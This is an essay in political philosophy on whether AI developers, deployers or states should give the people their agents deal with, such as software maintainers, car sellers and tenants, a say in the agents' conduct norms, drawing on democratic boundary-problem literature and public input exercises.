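
If the content of a norm matters so much, developers might do better to look for principles they can justify to everyone than to hold elections. Gabriel and Keeling take this approach in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which treats AI alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They reject two common views of what values AI should follow, that it should do what its user intends and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both views are incomplete where several parties are involved, and that both give too little weight to the need to justify how AI systems operate.

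In the maintainer's case, an agent that did only what its principal intended would send the fault report and keep chasing it. Requiring the agent to be honest and harmless too would stop it from exaggerating the fault, but not from chasing the report, since a few lost minutes hardly count as harm. Neither standard settles how to weigh the company's wish for a quick fix against the maintainer's free time, or against the safety of everybody else who uses the software. A principle that treated all these claims fairly might require the agent to check whether someone had already reported the fault, to disclose that it was software, and to stop when asked.

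That would give the maintainer consideration, some notice and a way to refuse, and a vote would seem to add little. But maintainers want different things, and some would welcome news of a security fault at midnight. A developer would probably have to consult them to find out what fair treatment required, even if it didn't think they had a right to be consulted.

Fair treatment may serve an applicant for a flat better than a vote would. A landlord has a good claim to evidence that an applicant can pay, and an applicant with irregular income has a good claim to a way of providing it. A fair principle might let the landlord's AI agent ask for proof but require it to accept savings or a guarantor in place of two years of accounts. In a citywide vote, people with salaries could easily outnumber freelancers and keep the requirement for accounts. The principle would not be enough alone, because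 a model may keep treating irregular incomes as suspicious whatever its developer has written down. Applicants would still need somewhere to complain, and someone outside the developer's company who could test the model.

Whether this is a rival to participation depends on where the principles come from. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), drawing on Gabriel's earlier work, suggests that they should come from a fair process of social deliberation and have people's active endorsement. If a developer only imagines such a process, it gives counterparties only careful consideration. If actual people deliberate, somebody has to choose them, which raises the boundary problem again.

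The same work mentions efforts to collect views from representative samples of society or from the communities that AI affects most. The choice between these can matter a great deal. In the imagined city with a million residents and 10,000 car dealers, a panel of 100 residents drawn by lot would include one dealer on average, and none more than a third of the time. A panel drawn from the people most affected by false deadlines would consist mainly of dealers.

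Fair treatment does least for a sitting tenant whose landlord enforces house rules through an agent. Even if the rules balanced everyone's claims perfectly, the tenant could object that the landlord may rewrite them at any time, much as the happy servant in Abizadeh's example could object to her enlightened master. Gabriel and Keeling could reply that the process is fair only if the tenants take part in it, but their account would then give the tenants a share in making the rules.

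## Whether a company must give outsiders a say in its agents' norms

A developer could admit that its norms affect car sellers, and a marketplace could admit that its rules bind traders, while both refused to let these people take part in making them. An argument against that refusal would run as follows:

1. The company ought to make its conduct norms democratically.
2. Everyone whom a decision affects (or subjects) should take part in it, if it ought to be democratic.
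3. The norms affect (or subject) counterparties.
4. Counterparties should therefore take part in making the norms.

The all-affected and all-subjected principles specify who should have a say in a decision that ought to be made democratically. Neither principle establishes that a company ought to choose its agents' conduct norms democratically, so the argument that outsiders must have a say needs separate support for that premise.

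Beckman's principle gives people a presumptive claim to inclusion only if the association they are subject to ought to be democratic. If it has good reason not to be, he thinks being subject to it doesn't count towards inclusion even weakly. For example, if an army should not elect its officers, a soldier's duty to obey them is no argument for a vote. A marketplace's traders could therefore have a strong claim or none, depending on whether the marketplace ought to be democratic, which Beckman leaves open.

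Fung's version of the all-affected principle has no such condition and applies to companies as well as governments. But it includes the missing premise without supporting it, so anyone who doubts that a company owes outsiders a say will doubt the principle for the same reason.

### Why a company might have to be democratic

Philosophers of workplace democracy have come closest to supplying the premise, though most of them have workers in mind. Stehr (2022), in *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy*, takes for granted that companies should be democratic and asks who should vote in them.

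Stehr offers one argument that bears on the premise. People may do many things that affect others because they have a right to run their own lives. Companies have no such right, on a view Stehr takes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. They also have limited liability, which helps them raise money, and they can keep accumulating influence for longer than a human lifetime. This argument weakens a developer's reply that it may design its product as it likes. It doesn't establish that car sellers are entitled to help with the design, since a company with no right to be left alone might still answer only to the law.

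González-Ricoy and Magaña argue in *The Demos of the Democratic Firm* that we can't settle who should have a vote in a company until we know why it should be democratic. If the reason is that bosses command workers, the vote should go to workers. During working hours, an employer replaces its workers' aims with its own, which is more than just getting in their way. A car seller who deals with a bluffing agent still aims to get a good price, but the bluff makes that harder.

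They add that a company needs open-ended authority over its staff. According to the economic theory they rely on, firms exist because telling employees what to do next is cheaper than renegotiating a contract whenever the market moves. The law can't specify in advance everything a boss may order without defeating the purpose of a firm, so workers need a share in running it. The law can usually limit a company's power over outsiders without this problem. For example, the state could forbid agents to invent deadlines without putting the developer out of business.

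That seems right about the car seller but less convincing about traders on a marketplace, whose obligations are open-ended too. Stehr describes suppliers that have invested so heavily in making parts for one car manufacturer that they can't switch to another. Their contracts leave quantities and specifications open, and the manufacturer can threaten to end them, so the suppliers are much like departments of the larger firm. A trader who finds nearly every customer through one marketplace is in a similar position, and González-Ricoy and Magaña allow that a supplier with only one possible buyer might count as subject to it. Even then, they suspect that competition law would help the supplier more than a vote.

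Under the all-affected principle, a company might instead have to be democratic because of how it affects outsiders. Stehr prefers this principle because companies have lobbied governments and won tax breaks from them without any formal authority over them, and a principle based only on subjection would miss such power. But a company also affects its competitors. If a developer's honest agents won customers from a rival whose agents bluffed, the rival would be entitled to vote on whether the developer's agents should stay honest. Stehr accepts that applying the principle consistently points towards replacing the market with democratic planning, which is a much larger change than giving counterparties a say in agents' norms.

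González-Ricoy and Magaña consider a narrower principle that includes only people whom a decision affects objectionably. This would exclude competitors who lose customers fairly and sellers whose offers a buyer turns down. It would presumably include sellers who lose money to an invented deadline. However, we would have to know that inventing deadlines is objectionable before we could tell who may vote on it, and by then a ban looks more sensible than a vote. González-Ricoy and Magaña draw a similar conclusion about pollution and unsafe products, which they think regulation can often prevent better than seats on a company's board.

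They also expect outsiders on a board to make a company harder to govern. Agreement takes longer when voters' interests differ more, managers with several goals have no common measure for ranking those goals, and each group finds it harder to tell whether the managers are serving it. These problems come from giving outsiders final authority. Some worker cooperatives and companies with employee directors already hear from suppliers and local communities through advisory bodies, which are much less of a burden.

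### Employees, outsiders and counterparties

In *The Boundary Problem of Democratising AI in the Workplace*, William Chan (2026) applies the boundary problem to AI companies. Chan takes "democratising AI" to mean widening participation in decisions about how to design, develop and govern AI. Ways to do this include bringing outsiders into a company's research and product design, putting them on its internal oversight bodies, and giving a democratic state more control over the company.

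To decide whether outsiders should have an equal say inside the company, Chan uses four criteria:

- The company's decisions affect their interests.
- They have solidarity with the other participants, through shared values or a shared culture.
- They are subject to the decisions, which for Chan means that the company coerces them into compliance.
- Including them has good effects, such as better decisions or participants who understand AI better.

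Employees largely meet these standards. They share a culture, and those who disobey senior managers risk losing influence or their jobs. Chan thinks non-employees satisfy only the condition about interests. A company should perhaps listen to them, but it need not give them an equal part in its research and oversight.

Chan doesn't discuss counterparties separately, and non-employees are in very different positions. The maintainer, the car seller and the applicant for a flat fit Chan's description of non-employees well, since the norms affect them and nobody in the company can give them orders. A marketplace's traders don't fit it, because the marketplace gives them orders even though they aren't employees. By Chan's criterion of subjection, traders who can't easily sell elsewhere may have nearly as good a claim against the marketplace as its staff do. They would have no such claim against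 the developer of the marketplace's agent, because the developer gives them no orders.

Solidarity is a strange requirement for a norm on bluffing, because such a norm governs how strangers treat each other, and strangers need rules partly because they have no solidarity to rely on. Solidarity may well help a team design a product, since people who trust one another argue less about motives. But a developer's staff could be very loyal to one another and to their customers and still agree unanimously that sellers can look after themselves. Chan would rather make companies democratic for their workers than admit outsiders, because he thinks managers who ignore their own ethics staff are unlikely to defer to strangers. He concedes, however, that workers might unanimously back a harmful policy if it made money, so he also wants the state to hold companies to account.

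Chan's argument about the effects of inclusion also applies differently when the outsiders are counterparties. He argues that people can learn about AI without sitting on a company's committees, and that defenders of inclusive decision-making usually assume that participants have some competence. But counterparties know things that the staff don't. A maintainer, for example, knows which fault reports are useful and what it is like to receive the same one repeatedly. The developer could get most of this knowledge by asking, so it supports consultation much better than it supports an equal vote.

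According to Chan, supporters of democratising AI face a dilemma. An equal say for outsiders needs a justification that nobody has given, while a lesser say is easy to justify but trivial, because companies already ask outsiders to try products before release. But those testers are usually future users. A company that makes buying agents has an obvious commercial reason to consult buyers, and hardly any reason to consult the people the agents buy from. Consulting car sellers, for example, would be a modest step that companies don't already take as a matter of course.

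### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

The philosopher Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes giving more people a bigger part in more decisions about AI. He raises five objections:

- The proposal rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy.
- It duplicates institutions that already govern AI.
- It uses a lot of resources, and this leads to injustice.
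- It is morally short-sighted, so the public will overlook some problems and create others.
- It is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that its supporters want to put right.

Himmelreich would prefer to make the administrative and executive parts of collective decision-making more democratic. So he would prefer a regulator that had to explain itself to the public to a citizens' panel inside a developer.

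Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reply to Himmelreich's objection about legitimacy. Himmelreich accepts that coercion or a pervasive impact on people's lives would call for democratic legitimation. But he thinks AI never has such an impact by itself, because it always belongs to some institution that already has the power in question. Landlords, for instance, turned people away long before they had AI agents. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that some institutions have their power only because of their algorithms. A social network or a search engine could not affect so many people's lives without them.

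The tenant's case suggests an even better answer. Once every large landlord uses the same model, one tendency in that model can keep a freelancer from renting in most of the city, a power no single landlord has ever had. This extends Wielinga and Buijsman's reply to a case they don't discuss, and it works only where one model is common enough to turn separate decisions into a single one. Himmelreich's objection still looks strong for the car seller, who meets a different buyer with a different agent each time.

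A pervasive impact also doesn't determine who should supply the legitimacy. Wielinga and Buijsman want more than regulation because they think being heard matters apart from its results. They draw on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who considers people dominated if others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no such influence in return. They also cite experiments, including one by Lee and colleagues in 2019 in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. People did not think the algorithm fairer when they were told how it worked, but they did when they could try out other divisions and discuss them, although 80% of the groups changed nothing.

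The experiment is weaker evidence for participation than it may seem. Wielinga and Buijsman point out that people may have approved of the division because trying the alternatives showed them it was the best available. The participants could also change their own outcome, which is closer to haggling over one car than to helping write a norm on haggling. And if a consultation makes people more content even when it changes nothing, a developer could use one to make a bad norm easier to accept.

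Himmelreich notes that the most marginalised people often lack the time and money to take part, which is also a serious worry for counterparties. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, and they accept that it is unfair to ask people to take part when they can't do so effectively. They also warn of exploitative inclusion, in which people do the work of explaining their situation and a company gets the benefit. For example, a developer might ask unpaid maintainers to spend their evenings advising it on how its agents could make less work for them.

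The strength of the duplication objection depends on the norm. Where the law already forbids certain lies in a sale, a panel of sellers on those lies would add little. But far fewer institutions protect maintainers who receive too many emails from software. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, argue that eight common arguments against democratising AI rest on misconceptions, while granting that it may have real drawbacks. Neither side's arguments prove the missing premise for counterparties. A company that controls access to housing or to a livelihood comes nearest to satisfying it, while a company whose agents haggle over used cars is far from doing so.

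### The developer, the deployer and the state

A counterparty with a good claim also has to know whom to bring it to, because the developer, the deployer and the state can each change how an agent behaves.

A developer's norm reaches the most people. If OpenAI changed its root rule on disruption, agents at thousands of companies would have a different rule the next day, and none of those companies could override it. But the developer knows little about flats or shipping times, and its counterparties could be anyone in the world.

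A deployer knows its counterparties better than the developer does and often has their addresses. A marketplace could quickly hold a vote of its traders, and a landlord could write to every tenant. The deployer also subjects these people to its rules, so both principles support a claim against it. However, it can't grant a request that the developer's root rules forbid. The deployer may also be a private person, and someone buying one car through an agent on his phone isn't expected to convene a panel of sellers first.

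The state can bind both developers and deployers, and it already has an electorate. People who live there are subject to its law, so to claim a say they need only the premise that a state should be democratic, which is much more familiar than the premise that a company should be. A law against false deadlines would protect a seller who had never heard of the developer. But voters choose a legislature on hundreds of issues at once, and agents' norms will rarely be among the most important to them. Himmelreich's proposal would help, since a regulator could invite comments on this one subject from the people who deal with agents most.

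Stehr mentions combining these places, so that people whom a company subjects through a contract would take part in its decisions and regulation would protect everyone else. Traders and sitting tenants would have a say in the deployer's decisions, while car sellers, maintainers and applicants would rely on the state. Stehr thinks a contract is the wrong test for who takes part, because a company can have great power over people it has no contract with, but allows that this arrangement may be more feasible than giving everyone affected a vote. It works as long as the people who rely on the state live in the state that does the regulating.

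Chan doubts that the boundary problem seriously threatens state control of AI companies. He argues that companies disregard democratic values because they are powerful and the state's checks on them are weak, and that letting more people vote would not obviously change either. This is fair for residents. A counterparty abroad has a more basic problem, because the checks may work well but exist to protect other people. Chan himself quotes Himmelreich's remark that "the society that lives under AI is the global society".

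### One maintainer and four countries

Suppose the maintainer is a Brazilian citizen living in Brazil. A German insurer that uses her software gets its agent from a deployer in Singapore, which runs a fault-reporting service for many customers using an American developer's model. The maintainer gets forty messages a month from agents. Thirty come from agents that run on the American model. Eight of those thirty come through the service in Singapore, and one of those eight comes from the insurer.

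| Country | Who is there | Messages a month that a rule made there could change | Can she vote there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The principal | 1 | No |
| Singapore | The deployer | 8 | No |
| United States | The developer | 30 | No |
| Brazil | The maintainer | 40 on paper, fewer in practice | Yes |

If each message takes her five minutes, a German rule could save her at most five minutes a month, and an American rule at most two and a half hours. Brazil could pass a law that covered all forty messages, for instance by requiring every agent that writes to someone in Brazil to check first whether anyone has already reported the fault. Brazil could enforce the law against companies with customers or property there. The service in Singapore may have neither, and might never learn that the law exists.

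If only people subject to a law have a claim to a say in it, she has a claim only in Brazil. An American law on how developers train their models requires nothing of her, and even Goodin's generous reading of laws that cover the whole world would include her only if the law claimed to bind her. She therefore has a vote only in the country that can do least about the emails she receives, which is an uncomfortable result for the all-subjected principle. A defender could reply that the principle concerns who may govern whom, and that America does not govern her by letting its companies send her email. That is true, but it does not spare her from having to read thirty messages.

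The all-affected principle gives her some claim in all four countries, and the largest in the United States if influence should follow stakes. But nobody will give a Brazilian a vote for Congress because of fault reports, and a vote would be far too much, since it would also cover American taxes and schools. An American regulator could more plausibly accept comments from abroad. The United States could also require its developers to let people anywhere refuse messages from their agents.

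In one respect, she can be heard more easily by the developer than by a state. A state would have to change its electoral law, and perhaps its constitution, to admit foreigners to its decisions, whereas a developer can just write to her. The developer may also be the only party able to fix her worst problem. If 25 companies' agents find the same fault, she will receive 25 messages even if each agent follows a rule of one message per fault. A developer could train its model to check the project's public list of known faults before writing. These are practical reasons for the developer to consult people like her, particularly those abroad. They don't show that it must share the decision with them, and no law or accepted principle obliges it even to consult them.

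### Public input exercises

Some companies have voluntarily asked the public about their models' behaviour. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes six levels for measuring how much power such an exercise gives the public. It illustrates them with rules on how AI may persuade people, which are closely related to a norm on bluffing.

At level 0, the company makes the rules. At level 1, a democratic process gives it recommendations, which it interprets as it wishes. At level 2, the process produces finished rules that take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand. At level 3, the rules are binding as long as they are feasible. At level 4, a binding process starts automatically when some condition is met, so the company no longer chooses when to ask. At level 5, the participants also control how and when such processes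 take place. Ovadya and colleagues don't recommend the highest level for everything, because a process with badly informed or unrepresentative participants could bind a company to a bad decision.

An early exercise was Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI in 2023. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be roughly representative of the public, proposed principles for an AI system and rated one another's proposals. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and used them to train a research model. It later used one of them in training a model that it released. Ovadya and colleagues treat the exercise as informing the company, which corresponds to level 1.

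OpenAI did something similar in 2025, when it asked more than 1,000 people in various countries how its models should behave. It compared their views with its Model Spec, found that they mostly agreed, and made some changes where they did not. OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on, so this too belongs at level 1. Meta has held larger forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in which, according to Tech Policy Press, thousands of people from around the world discussed questions such as whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots.

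These exercises recruited people as members of the public, and none set out to recruit counterparties. A representative sample would include some counterparties by chance, but it would usually miss small groups entirely. If 5,000 of the roughly 340 million people in the United States maintained widely used software, a random sample of 1,000 Americans would have about a 1.5% chance of including one.

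How a question is worded matters as much as who is asked. The same person might say an agent should bluff if the question is about helping them buy a car, but say it should be honest if the question is about how it treats them as a seller. Meta's question about romance was about users, so a developer could not learn from the answers, however many or thoughtful, how an agent should treat people who aren't users.

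Ovadya and colleagues note that every such process starts with a remit, which says what the participants will decide, and a population they are drawn from. A developer consulting counterparties could ask a panel whether an agent may invent a deadline, and draw the panel in equal numbers from people who had recently bought a car and people who had recently sold one. It could promise to adopt the panel's rule unless that rule proved unlawful or technically impossible, which would go well beyond level 1. Choosing equal numbers is already an answer to the boundary problem, and dealers, who sell far more cars than anyone else, might reasonably object.
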